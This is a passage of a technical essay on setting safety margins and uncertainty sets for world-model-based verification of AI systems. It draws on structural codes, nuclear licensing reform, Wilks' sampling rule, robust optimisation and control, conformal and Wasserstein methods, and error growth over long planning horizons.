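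Structural design contains much pessimism of this kind that is not included in any factor, which JRC calls *hidden safety*. Engineers use simplified models that err on the safe side, assume severe load patterns, ignore the reserve that steel has after it starts to yield, and round dimensions up. Manufacturers aim above the required quality to avoid failing acceptance tests. An engineer who replaces a crude model with an exact one but keeps the same factor may therefore unintentionally reduce the real margin. The same could happen to a developer who replaces a coarse world model with a more accurate one but keeps the same threshold.

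### How American nuclear licensing unstacked its assumptions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had this problem with its own rules. If a reactor core loses its cooling water in a loss-of-coolant accident, for example because a pipe breaks, emergency systems must keep the metal cladding around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). From 1974, a regulation called Appendix K prescribed pessimistic assumptions for calculating whether they would.

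In 1988 the commission replaced this requirement with a choice of methods. It explained in the Federal Register (1988) that the prescribed assumptions had served the public well in 1974, when there was great uncertainty about emergency cooling. Research since then had shown that the cladding would stay much cooler than the prescribed calculation predicted, so the rule was needlessly restricting some reactors.

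Operators could now use a realistic model, provided they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty, and showed with "a high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. The commission regarded the 95th percentile as adequate. ACRS, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, noted in a letter that the limits had not changed. The caution that had been spread through many assumptions became one stated allowance at the end, so a reviewer could see how large it was.

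Some plants could use the released margin to raise their power. Limits in other hardware would keep the increase to about 5%, which the commission valued at $18 million to $127 million per plant. It judged the added risk negligible, because large pipe breaks are very rare and 5% more power means less than 5% more radioactive material that could escape. It also expected some safety gains, because operators could arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck the reactor vessel, and could spend money on more important dangers.

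One commenter objected that the rule rested on cost savings alone and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The commission replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as it does. That seems right, and the commission had fourteen years of experiments to support its change, while the operator who lowered the delivery robot's assumed walking speed had no comparable evidence. But the commission also conceded that a plant with 5% more power runs closer to the temperature limit, so plants that raised their power used up part of the margin that the experiments had shown to be unnecessary.

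Appendix K also approved a formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, that could err on the optimistic side by overestimating how quickly heat leaves the fuel. The commission let operators keep using the formula in models that were already approved, because those models were still pessimistic overall. The permission would lapse once changes to a model lowered its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, because the remaining pessimism might no longer offset the error.

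A related rule would suit any world model that developers keep revising. Operators must report errors and changes in their model within 30 days once their sizes, regardless of direction, add up to more than 50°F. Two 40°F errors in opposite directions leave the model's answer unchanged but count as 80°F, because they show that the model is less trustworthy than it looked.

In an internal memo, Minners, who headed one of the commission's safety branches, called the draft's treatment of uncertainty a "fatal flaw" because it never specified how much conservatism to require, so reviewers would have to decide case by case. The final rule still contains only the phrase about a high level of probability, and the 95% figure appears in the accompanying explanation.

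The old method also remained legal, and NRC (1999) reports that most evaluations still relied on it eleven years later. Several commenters had predicted that some operators would gain nothing from a realistic analysis. Others used realistic analyses to raise power and lengthen fuel cycles, a practice that *Rank statistics and bootstrap* describes as widespread.

### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic analysis has to show that the 95th percentile of the peak temperature is below the limit. The statistician Samuel Wilks found a way to do this without working out the whole distribution. The analyst runs the simulation 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and takes the highest temperature. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The analyst can therefore be at least 95% confident that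 the highest result is no lower than the 95th percentile. With 58 runs, the confidence would be only 94.9%.

Engineers call this a 95/95 statement. The number 59 doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the distribution, which makes the method attractive for complicated models. It also avoids stacking, because the inputs vary together in each run instead of all being set to their worst values.

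Wilks' formula adds some conservatism of its own. In a test in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017), the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and the formula gave 2.313, about 41% too high. Larger samples help because the analyst can discard the most extreme results. The second highest of 93 runs also supports a 95/95 statement, as does the third highest of 124. Even so, *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method* found that using the third highest result for the APR1400 reactor gave a temperature nearly 100 K above the true 95th percentile. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that a regulator may like such inefficient methods for the margin they add. An operator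 who can do thousands of runs doesn't have to accept that extra margin.

A verifier could use the same rule by drawing 59 worlds at random from a probabilistic world model and simulating the proposed action in each. If none ends in failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that the action's failure probability under the model is at most 5%. That is far too weak for most purposes. A 5% failure probability is acceptable in reactor licensing because it applies only after a pipe has broken, which almost never happens. To show with the same confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, a verifier would need about 30,000 simulations without a failure.

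Repeated attempts weaken the rule further. An action whose risk is just over 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 runs. If an AI proposes ten such actions and carries out whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Bringing the overall chance back below 5% takes only 104 fresh runs for each of the ten actions. But the developers have to count the attempts, and there are very many when a planner searches through millions of actions.

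### Failures that no distribution covers

The calculations so far treat failure as a matter of chance, as when an unusually heavy load is placed on an unusually weak beam. The philosophers Neelke Doorn, Sven Ove Hansson and Niklas Möller object that this leaves out human error and ways of failing that nobody has thought of.

Partial factors for buildings don't account for human error, which is a large omission. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, review many studies that attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. They warn that the figure is so high partly because investigators stop once they find a mistake and don't ask what led to it. The revised EN 1990 has a note that it "does not make allowance for gross human errors", and the JCSS targets also exclude human error and ignorance. Thorburn and MacArthur,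 two engineers who wrote as the European codes were arriving, thought that too much attention to partial factors disguised the real danger.

A β of 3.5 therefore does not mean that one structure in 4,300 will fail. Mistakes make failures more common than the formula implies, while hidden safety makes them rarer. JRC reports that, excluding gross errors, observed failure rates are generally small compared with calculated ones. The two biases may not cancel.

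*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, but safety factors remain essential against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

The example structure supports them up to a point. If a builder's mistake removes a fifth of the structure's strength, the version with mean strength 183 has a 1.4% chance of failing. The version with mean strength 231 has a chance of about 1 in 5,300, even though its margin wasn't chosen to allow for builders' mistakes. If the mistake removes half the strength, even the stronger version has about a 1 in 5 chance of failing.

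A margin can protect against an unforeseen cause of failure only if that cause affects the quantity the margin is measured in. An extra metre of clearance helps when people walk fast and when the delivery robot's brakes are wet or its sensors are slow, but it does not protect a person the sensors fail to detect.

Engineers have other defences for such cases. The revised EN 1990 adds guidance on checking designs and inspecting construction. It also explicitly requires *robustness*, which means that an unforeseen event must not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. Formichi's example is Ronan Point, the London tower block that partly collapsed in 1968 after a gas explosion in one flat. Neither measure requires a probability. For an AI system, the counterparts would be independent review of the world model and a cap on the harm that any single wrong decision can do. Both deserve some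 of the effort that would otherwise go into raising β from 3.5 to 4.75.

### Setting a margin without a record of failures

Structural engineers can use doubtful failure probabilities because they compare new designs with old ones. JRC cites the international standard ISO 2394, which advises calibrating acceptable failure probabilities against well-established cases that experience has shown to be reliable enough. If the formula is wrong by a factor of ten for old bridges, it is probably wrong by about the same factor for new ones, so a new bridge with the same β as an old one should be about as safe.

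Even this record rarely shows when a code is too strict, although it can show when one is too lax. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so nobody knows how much strength they have in reserve.

Nobody has a comparable record for capable AI systems acting in open environments. Their developers would have to convert β directly into a failure probability, and the result depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. If they know only the mean and standard deviation of the margin R − S, a standard inequality guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 1/(1 + β²). At a β of 3.5 this bound is 7.5%, more than 300 times the figure for a normal distribution. In the earlier example β could never exceed 10, so no amount of extra strength would bring the bound below about 1%. A lower bound requires either a good reason to believe the tail has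 a particular shape or a great deal of data. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 4,300, a developer would need nearly 13,000 independent and representative trials without a failure.

Such trials are also harder to obtain for an AI than for a bridge. Past traffic is a fair guide to the traffic a bridge will carry, but a planner's actions help determine which situations it meets, so situations sampled before it was switched on may not represent those it meets afterward.

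The delivery robot shows how a standard deviation can be misleading. Suppose the robot needs an average of 2.8 m of clearance when a person walks straight at it, with a combined standard deviation of 0.27 m from variation in walking speed, braking and sensing. With 4 m available, β is about 4.5 and the chance of a collision is about 4 in a million. Now suppose one person in a thousand is a running child, for whom the robot needs 5.5 m. The standard deviation rises only to 0.28 m and β falls to 4.2, which implies a collision chance of about 1 in 90,000. But the robot will hit almost every such child, so the true chance is about 1 in 1,000.

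The error comes from treating walkers and runners as one population, so measuring the standard deviation more precisely wouldn't help. A modeller who knows about the children should model them as a separate case, and either give that case a probability or require the robot to be safe whenever it could occur.

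## Choosing which possible worlds to guard against

A running child is only one of the things that can go wrong for the delivery robot. A modeller has to decide how large each source of error can get, which determines the size of the uncertainty set. They also have to decide which errors can be large at the same time, which partly determines its shape. Two sets can contain the real outcome equally often and still leave a planner with very different choices.

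Two fields have worked out what these decisions cost. In robust optimisation, a planner looks for the best plan among those that stay acceptable everywhere in the uncertainty set. Robust control does the same for feedback controllers, which measure a machine's output and keep correcting it. (Other methods weight the possible worlds by evidence instead of drawing a hard boundary around them.)

### A budget for how much goes wrong at once

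In 1973 the operations researcher Allen Soyster published the most cautious version of robust optimisation, which stacks pessimistic assumptions by giving every uncertain number its worst value at the same time. A plan made this way is safe however the errors are related, as long as each number stays within its range.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim showed how to relax this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The modeller picks a budget Γ, and the plan has to hold when any Γ of the uncertain coefficients take their worst values and the rest keep their expected ones. A budget of zero gives the ordinary plan, and a budget equal to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's plan.

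In one of their experiments, a packing problem, the planner chooses from 200 items to get as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each item's weight may be off by 10% in either direction.

| Items assumed to be at their heaviest | Bound on the chance of overload | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| about 3 | 45% | 0.13% |
| about 37 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 82 | 5 in a billion | 3.29% |
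| all 200 | 0 | 5.5% |

Guarding against every possible world sacrifices about three and a half times as much value as reducing the risk to 0.57%. Even that loss is tolerable here, because the errors are small and the planner can leave out the least valuable items first. The loss depends heavily on the problem. With a person four metres away, the delivery robot could not use any of its forward speeds under the sprinter model.

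The budget works because independent errors tend to cancel. For n independent errors that are as likely to be high as low, Bertsimas and Sim's bound on the chance of violating the constraint is approximately 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Γ is the budget. Keeping this bound below 1% therefore requires a budget of about 1 + 2.33√n.

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget for a 1% risk | Share of the coefficients |
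|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 84% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 200 | 34 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

With only five uncertain coefficients, the budget doesn't make the model any less conservative. If each error is equally likely to be at either extreme, all five are bad together one time in 32, which is more than 1%. So the budget helps a great deal with a warehouse inventory, which has many uncertain coefficients, and very little with a robot that has five, unless the modeller knows more about how the errors are distributed.

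The count should also include only the coefficients that the plan uses. A plan that packs 20 items needs a budget of about 11. If the modeller sets the budget at 34 because the catalogue lists 200 items, the plan is unintentionally held to Soyster's full pessimism. Letting the budget vary with the plan avoids this.

Correlated errors, by contrast, can make the budget too small. Suppose all 200 items stood in the same rain or dried in the same shed, so that their weights are all off by the same percentage, anywhere from −10% to +10%. If the items have similar weights, a budget of 34 covers a common error of up to 34/200, or 17%, of the maximum. The common error exceeds that about 41% of the time, although the probability given by the formula is less than 1%.

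A much weaker correlation also raises the chance of overload. If every error is at one extreme or the other and any two have a correlation of 0.05, the chance is roughly 23%, and getting it back to 1% would take a budget of about 109. Detecting a correlation that weak between two particular items takes well over a thousand joint observations.

Bertsimas and Sim's remedy is to apply the budget to the underlying causes, such as moisture or a badly calibrated scale, instead of to the coefficients. This repairs the bound if the causes really are independent. But there are usually far fewer causes than coefficients, and the table shows how little a budget saves when the list is short. A modeller who discovers that 200 errors come from six causes has learned that most of the apparent saving was never available. (Plans with many steps raise a further question, whether the worst case may choose new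 coefficients at each step.)

Other shapes account for the connections between parameters. Soyster's set is a box, whose corners are the worlds where every parameter is extreme at once. An ellipsoid leaves out those corners. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) proposes a set that limits how far related parameters may differ from one another, and compares all three shapes at a range of sizes. Plans made with the box had the lowest average costs but much higher worst-case costs, and the other two shapes mostly did better overall. The box probably did worse because shrinking it enough to make its plans affordable excludes large errors in any single parameter. The ellipsoid did slightly better than the smooth set in the worst cases, but the smooth set is usually easier to optimise over.

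### How the shape decides which controllers pass

The shape of the set of possible worlds matters more when there is feedback, because a small modelling error can go round the loop, return larger and eventually make the system unstable. Control engineers represent the error as an unknown block attached to the known part of the loop. In the *small-gain test*, they multiply the known part's maximum amplification of a signal by the error's maximum amplification. If the product is below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable.

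This test assumes the error is *unstructured*, so it allows any error of the given size, including one where a command meant for one motor affects another. If each motor actually has its own separate error, passing the test is sufficient for stability but, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, "far from necessary". The *structured singular value*, written μ, is calculated from only the errors of the permitted form. The smallest such error that destabilises the loop has size 1/μ, so if engineers scale the errors to a maximum size of 1, a controller passes when μ is below 1.

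NASA's workshop lecture *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A machine has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and two outputs. The first output changes at a rate of v₁ + 10v₂ and the second at a rate of v₂. The controller sets each input to minus the matching output.

Suppose first that each input is merely stronger or weaker than the model says. The two errors never reinforce each other, and the loop stays stable for any errors below 100%. Now suppose instead that a fraction ε of the first command leaks into the second input. The loop's behaviour then depends on the roots of

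s² + (2 + 10ε)s + 1 = 0

and it stops being stable when the middle coefficient reaches zero, at ε = −0.2. A leak of one fifth with the sign reversed is enough, because the machine multiplies whatever reaches the second input by ten. NASA puts the smallest destabilising error of any form at 0.196.

If the engineers think each input may be off by 30%, the structured analysis accepts this controller and the small-gain test rejects it. Which result is right depends on whether such a leak is physically possible, and NASA's lecture leaves that judgment to the engineer. The rejection is a false alarm if the motors have separate wiring and gears, but it may be the only warning anyone gets if they share a power supply.

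*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) shows that the wrong shape can cause errors in both directions. It models a distillation column, which splits a mixture into two products. A controller keeps both products pure by adjusting two flows, and each adjustment may be off by 20%, or more if it is fast.

In one arrangement, the controller sets the outflow of the top product and the column's boiling rate. With independent errors in the two flows, μ is 0.95, so the controller meets its performance requirement in every permitted world. Treating the errors as a single unstructured block raises μ to about 4.1, so the controller clearly fails. The block includes worlds where an error in the boiling rate changes the product outflow, although nothing in this column causes such an effect. These worlds raise μ because purity is very sensitive to that outflow.

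In the other arrangement, the controller adjusts the boiling rate and the flow of liquid back into the column. For a controller built by inverting the model, μ is 5.78. In a simulation with 20% errors in opposite directions, the product compositions overshot to about six times the requested change. But when Skogestad and colleagues moved errors of the same size from the column's inputs to its outputs, μ fell to 0.96. A verifier using a set containing only these output errors would have approved a controller that performs very badly with ordinary valve errors.

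They also found that in this second arrangement it made no difference whether the input errors were treated as independent or as a single block. Modeling the structure of the uncertainty is therefore worthwhile only where it changes the answer. They advise lumping sources of uncertainty together whenever possible, partly because a model with many separate sources may be very conservative, with a worst case that hardly ever occurs.

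The opposite failure is to optimise for one world and guard against no others. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, a common optimal controller, is designed for the best average performance, assuming that the model is exact and the noise has a known distribution. If its sensors report the machine's full state perfectly, it is guaranteed to keep the machine stable as long as the actuator has at least half its modelled strength. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that no guarantee remains when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

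In Doyle's example the loop goes unstable once the actuator is stronger than modelled by a fraction 1/(df), where

d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances and q is the weight on good performance. The controller is always optimal for the world it was designed for. Yet an actuator 5.6% too strong is enough to make the system unstable when σ and q are both 1, and an error of 0.01% is enough when both are 10,000.

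Assuming more noise makes the design in this example less robust, because the assumed disturbance hits both of the machine's state variables at once. Many engineers at the time regarded assuming more noise as a way to make a design more robust, and it does work very well if the disturbance enters only through the actuator. At a million times the original level, the loop then tolerates an actuator six times too strong.

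### Letting data set the size

Once the modeller has chosen the set's shape, there are three common ways to use data to decide its size.

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, replaced the infinite set of possible worlds with a random sample. The designer draws N worlds and finds the best design that works in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the number needed:

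N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With confidence 1 − β, the design then fails in at most a fraction ε of all worlds, including those nobody sampled. Here d is the number of quantities the designer optimises.

In one example, a filter with d = 3 requires 5,206 samples for ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰. The resulting filter guarantees an output variance of at most 1.16 in 99% of worlds. In the expected world its output variance is about 0.12, whereas a filter designed for that world alone would have none. Raising confidence by lowering β to 10⁻²⁰ less than doubles the number of samples, but reducing risk by lowering ε to 10⁻⁴ increases it to about 520,000.

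When d is 1, the exact condition behind this formula reduces to Wilks' rule. When d is 3, the same 5% risk and 95% confidence take 124 samples instead of 59. More samples are needed because the designer sees them before choosing the design. A large learned policy with a million adjustable parameters would need about 200 million samples for a 1% risk. The theorem also requires the problem to be convex, and training a neural network is a nonconvex problem. Later work covers some nonconvex problems, but it would usually be more practical to train the policy by other means and then check the finished version on fresh samples.

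All this assumes that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. Campi and colleagues also allow a distribution that only expresses how much importance the modeller attaches to different worlds, in which case ε isn't a frequency of failure. If the distribution changes after deployment, the guarantee no longer holds. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), a study of using the electric vehicles in a car park as a battery, notes that it is extremely hard to prove anything without a known link between the old and new distributions.

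*Conformal prediction* works with a predictor of any quality. The modeller measures its errors on n fresh cases, ranks them from smallest to largest, and uses one near the top as the radius of a set around the next prediction. For the set to miss at most a fraction α of cases, the radius should be the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026, *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*). With 99 cases and α = 1%, this is the largest error. With fewer cases, no finite radius guarantees this miss rate, and α = 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999 cases.

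The method does not require knowing the distribution, but the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the old cases and the new one together would not change their joint distribution. This condition fails for a robot calibrated in August and used in December, and for a robot whose presence changes how people walk.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it is an average over all the calibration sets the modeller might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a stronger guarantee that holds, with stated confidence, for the set the modeller did collect. With 99 calibration cases, there is a 37% chance that the radius covers less than 99% of future cases. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 calibration cases. A verifier that will reuse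 one radius a million times should have the stronger guarantee.

Even then, the coverage is an average over situations. If one pedestrian in 200 is a running child, a set can miss every such child and still cover 99.5% of pedestrians. Long and colleagues note that exact guarantees for each situation are generally impossible without assumptions about the distribution, so the modeller has to name the groups that matter and calibrate for each.

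The third method puts a boundary around probability distributions instead of outcomes. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within some radius of the observed data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that if the radius is chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β, the worst-case expected cost over the set is an upper bound on the true expected cost with the same confidence.

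Making the radius small enough can require a lot of data. The delivery robot, moving at 2 m/s with a person four metres away, is safe if the person moves no faster than 2.5 m/s. If nobody in the data exceeds 1.5 m/s, a distribution within radius r can still have a fraction r of people moving 1 m/s faster, which is enough to reach that limit. A harm limit of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires a radius of 0.0001 m/s. If walking speeds vary by about 0.2 m/s, estimating their distribution that precisely takes data on several million pedestrians. Counting how many people exceed 2.5 m/s would take about 30,000.

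The set needs a larger sample, but it also covers small changes in the distribution. At this radius, those changes amount to only one additional runner in 10,000. The amount of data needed generally grows with the number of uncertain quantities. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data, although some problems have enough structure to avoid this. Long and colleagues add that a certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

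### Loose sets, tight sets and changed conditions

Recent experiments suggest that none of these methods is reliably tight. Long and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the error distribution. Conformal prediction relies on the few largest errors in the sample, so it overshoots when those errors are far apart. A good Wasserstein radius may avoid the overshoot, but it is hard to choose. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* tries to learn the radius from data, and reports reliable calibration in controlled settings but no consistent gain in tightness or decision quality.

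With very little data, increasing safety quickly reduces usefulness. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) used only 20 samples and a reliability target of 90%. A radius of 0.3 or more met the target on new data on average, but the objective value that the method could guarantee became drastically worse as the radius grew. The paper recommends making the radius as large as possible, which suits reliability but doesn't help anyone who also needs a minimum level of usefulness.

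Overly conservative thresholds can help when conditions change. *CARE* (2026) is a safety layer that flags possible omissions in AI summaries of medical records, with a target of at most 15% violations. When its developers calibrated it on one collection of records and tested it on another, it met the target in 19 of 20 combinations and had 15.5% violations in the other. The thresholds were far stricter than necessary for the calibration data, which left enough margin for the change in nearly every case, but they were also inefficient on the new data. The developers still recommend recalibrating, which is sensible because nothing guaranteed that the margin would be large enough.

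Tighter certificates leave less margin for error. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only when they are certified to be accurate enough, including one that sorts requests to a digital assistant. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the existing policy's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mixture raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

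That repair works only if nothing but the mix of inputs has changed. When similar-looking inputs begin to lead to different outcomes, reweighting has no information with which to correct for the change. In the same experiments, after a 5% change of this kind, recalibrating with fresh labels roughly halved the number of answers, and at 10% the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was too slow to help. After 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

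The delivery robot could face both kinds of change. If a school opens nearby, the robot will meet a higher proportion of children, and an operator with separate data on children can reweight the data to match. If adults learn that the robot always stops and start stepping out in front of it, they will still look the same to the camera. Only new observations of their behaviour will reveal the change, and the robot will meet many of these adults before the operator has enough observations. This is a good reason to deliberately keep a stated amount of slack where people can adapt to the machine.

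### Choosing the shape before the size

Chen and colleagues show how much a set's shape can matter even when its coverage is fixed. They illustrate three sets that each contain 85% of outcomes. The method has turned one of them away from the directions where the decision would lose most, and that set has the smallest worst-case loss.

Using a set shaped this way for safety needs care, because it tends to leave out the most harmful outcomes. The proof remains valid if the harm budget counts every uncovered outcome as harmful, but the uncovered 15% would use up any reasonable budget. It is safer to base the shape on physical causes and use this kind of learning only to choose among the shapes those causes allow.

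Chen and colleagues' order of work is worth copying in any case. They learn the shape on one set of data and then set the size on another. Using the same data for both makes the set too small, because the shape has already adapted to the accidents of that sample. For a safety-verifying world model, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. List the causes of error instead of the coefficients they affect, and note which causes can occur together. Keep different populations separate.
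2. Work out where each cause enters the system and what it cannot reach. Every exclusion, such as "the motors never interfere with each other", needs its own evidence.
3. Run the verifier with a rough size and inspect the worst case behind each rejection. If engineers can show that it could not happen, change the shape to exclude it. If it could happen, leave it in.
4. Freeze the shape. Take the permitted chance of leaving the set from the harm budget, and use fresh data to find the size that achieves it.
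5. Test the set again on situations that the system's own planner has produced.
6. Write down which changes in conditions would invalidate the size, and what the system may do until someone has recalibrated it.

People are most tempted to skip the third step, because it is quicker to shrink the whole set of possible worlds until the action passes. A safety factor that enlarges the set equally in all directions is no better targeted, since most of the extra caution may go in directions where there was no danger.

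A set is probably too large if its misses are much rarer than intended. For example, if a set meant to miss 1% of cases misses none of 1,000 new and independent cases, something is wrong, because that would happen by chance only about once in 23,000 times. Other signs are a budget larger than the number of uncertain quantities in the plan, rejections that all depend on one combination nobody can explain, and a system that refuses everything after a modest recalibration.

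Twenty misses in those 1,000 cases would suggest that the set is too small, since a set that met its limit would produce that many only about 0.3% of the time. Misses that cluster on the same wet morning or at the same crossing suggest that errors the model treats as independent have a common cause. It is also a bad sign if actions chosen by the planner produce more misses than actions chosen at random, or if a passing controller fails when someone moves one parameter slightly outside its range. If the limit is 10⁻⁴, though, a set that misses ten times too often will still show no misses in 1,000 cases more than a third of the time.

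## Planning over long horizons without letting worst cases multiply

An uncertainty set that is the right size for one prediction can still be useless for a plan, which depends on many predictions in sequence. If the delivery robot makes a decision every half second, 90 minutes on the pavement takes more than 10,000 steps. A verifier that assumes the worst case at every step may predict so much danger that no plan passes. Only part of this growth in predicted danger reflects real risk, and the rest comes from how the verifier calculates.

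### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error of at most ε. The error is at most ε after one step and ε + Lε after two. After H steps the sum comes to

ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Hε if L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01:

| L | Error bound after 10 steps | After 50 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | none |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |
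| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |

Better data helps little when L is above 1. If a plan can tolerate an error of 1, it can run for 25 steps with the values in the first row, and for only 48 with a model ten times as accurate at each step. Getting L below 1 removes the limit, and most remedies for long horizons are ways of doing that.

The chance of model error also accumulates over a long plan. If a model has probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on confidence after n steps. With an ε of 10⁻⁴, the bound falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps, and keeping it at 99% requires an ε of about one in a million. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so an ε measured in the first week may be too low for the second year.

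The formula requires the chance of error at each step to be at most ε *given that the model has been right so far*. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that this is a stronger condition than a limit on each step's overall chance of error. Under the weaker condition, the guaranteed probability of making no error over n steps is only 1 − nε, which falls to 0 after 10,000 steps if ε is 10⁻⁴. But if the only possible mistake is permanent, like weak ground under a foundation, the risk over 10,000 steps is the same 10⁻⁴ as over one. A risk of 10⁻⁴ per step is therefore compatible with a total risk anywhere from 10⁻⁴ to 1.

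A third kind of growth is in the error of a plan's estimated value. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning (which trains agents by reward), bounds this error. Suppose the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability at each step, and each step yields a reward between 0 and 1. After t steps, at most tδ of the probability is misplaced. Adding this up over H steps gives an error of at most δH(H − 1)/2, a bound that grows with the square of the horizon.

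Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that part of this growth comes from the proof. The usual argument misplaces a fresh δ at every step even when there is hardly any correctly placed probability left. They tracked the remaining overlap instead, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 1% and correctly predicted rewards, the two bounds are:

| Steps | Largest possible total reward | Usual bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
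|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The usual bound for 1,000 steps is five times the largest reward the agent could collect. The newer bound is still large, and no proof can improve on it without further assumptions. For the discounted version of the problem, Lobel and Parr constructed two worlds whose values differ by exactly the bound. In one, the agent collects its reward forever, and in the other, it has a small chance at each step of permanently entering a state with no rewards.

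Model error usually grows more slowly with the horizon for a safety specification than for a reward, because the specification concerns only whether harm happens at all. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a study of world models for agents that do machine-learning work, uses the relevant bound, which is that the predicted and real distributions differ by at most Hδ after H steps. If the model treats harm as a state that nothing can leave, the error in the probability of harm is also at most Hδ, so it grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. Even so, δ must be very small. A δ of one in a million adds up to 10⁻³ over 1,000 steps, ten times the limit in ARIA's example.

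### Boxes that swell

A verifier for a moving system often computes a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. The exact set soon has a complicated shape, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler set before computing the next step. The enclosure adds states the system can't reach, the next step carries them forward, and another enclosure adds more. Engineers call this buildup the *wrapping effect*.

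Suppose a system turns by 45 degrees at each step, like a satellite circling its planet in eight steps, and its possible positions start out as an upright square. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. The verifier then rotates that box, draws a new upright box around the result, and repeats this at every step. After a full turn the real square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and covers 256 times the area.

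In the error formula, the rotation has an L of 1, and boxing raises it to 1.41. If each step also adds a new error of 0.01 in any direction, the real error after 50 steps is at most 0.5, while the boxed bound is about 810,000. A modeller who sees only the boxed bound may wrongly conclude that the system is chaotic.

One way to estimate how much a computed set of reachable states overstates what can happen is to compare it with the space filled by many simulated runs. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) did this for a simulated quadrotor. At five times the usual horizon, the median computed set had 18.6 times the volume that dense sampling found. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces and computing each separately reduced the ratio to 6.2. Both figures exclude runs whose computed sets became infinitely large, so they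 make the method look somewhat better than it is. Sampling also misses rare extremes, so any such ratio is an upper estimate of the overstatement.

Splitting multiplies the work by the number of pieces. Another remedy is to compute several steps at once and enclose only the result. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this *symbolic* reachability and the step-by-step method *concrete* reachability. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), the symbolic method gives tighter sets but takes more computation.

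A third option is a better shape than a box. Many tools use *zonotopes*, symmetrical shapes built by adding line segments together. A zonotope can follow a rotation exactly, but it gains segments at every step, so the tool has to simplify it now and then. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure what boxing a segment g will cost once the next step's map M has acted on it:

W = ‖ |M| |g| ‖ − ‖ Mg ‖

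The inner bars remove minus signs, and the outer bars add up the sizes of the entries. For the 45-degree turn, boxing the segment (1, 1) before the step gives a total of 2.83 and boxing it afterwards gives 1.41, so boxing early adds 1.41. For the segment (1, 0), boxing early adds nothing.

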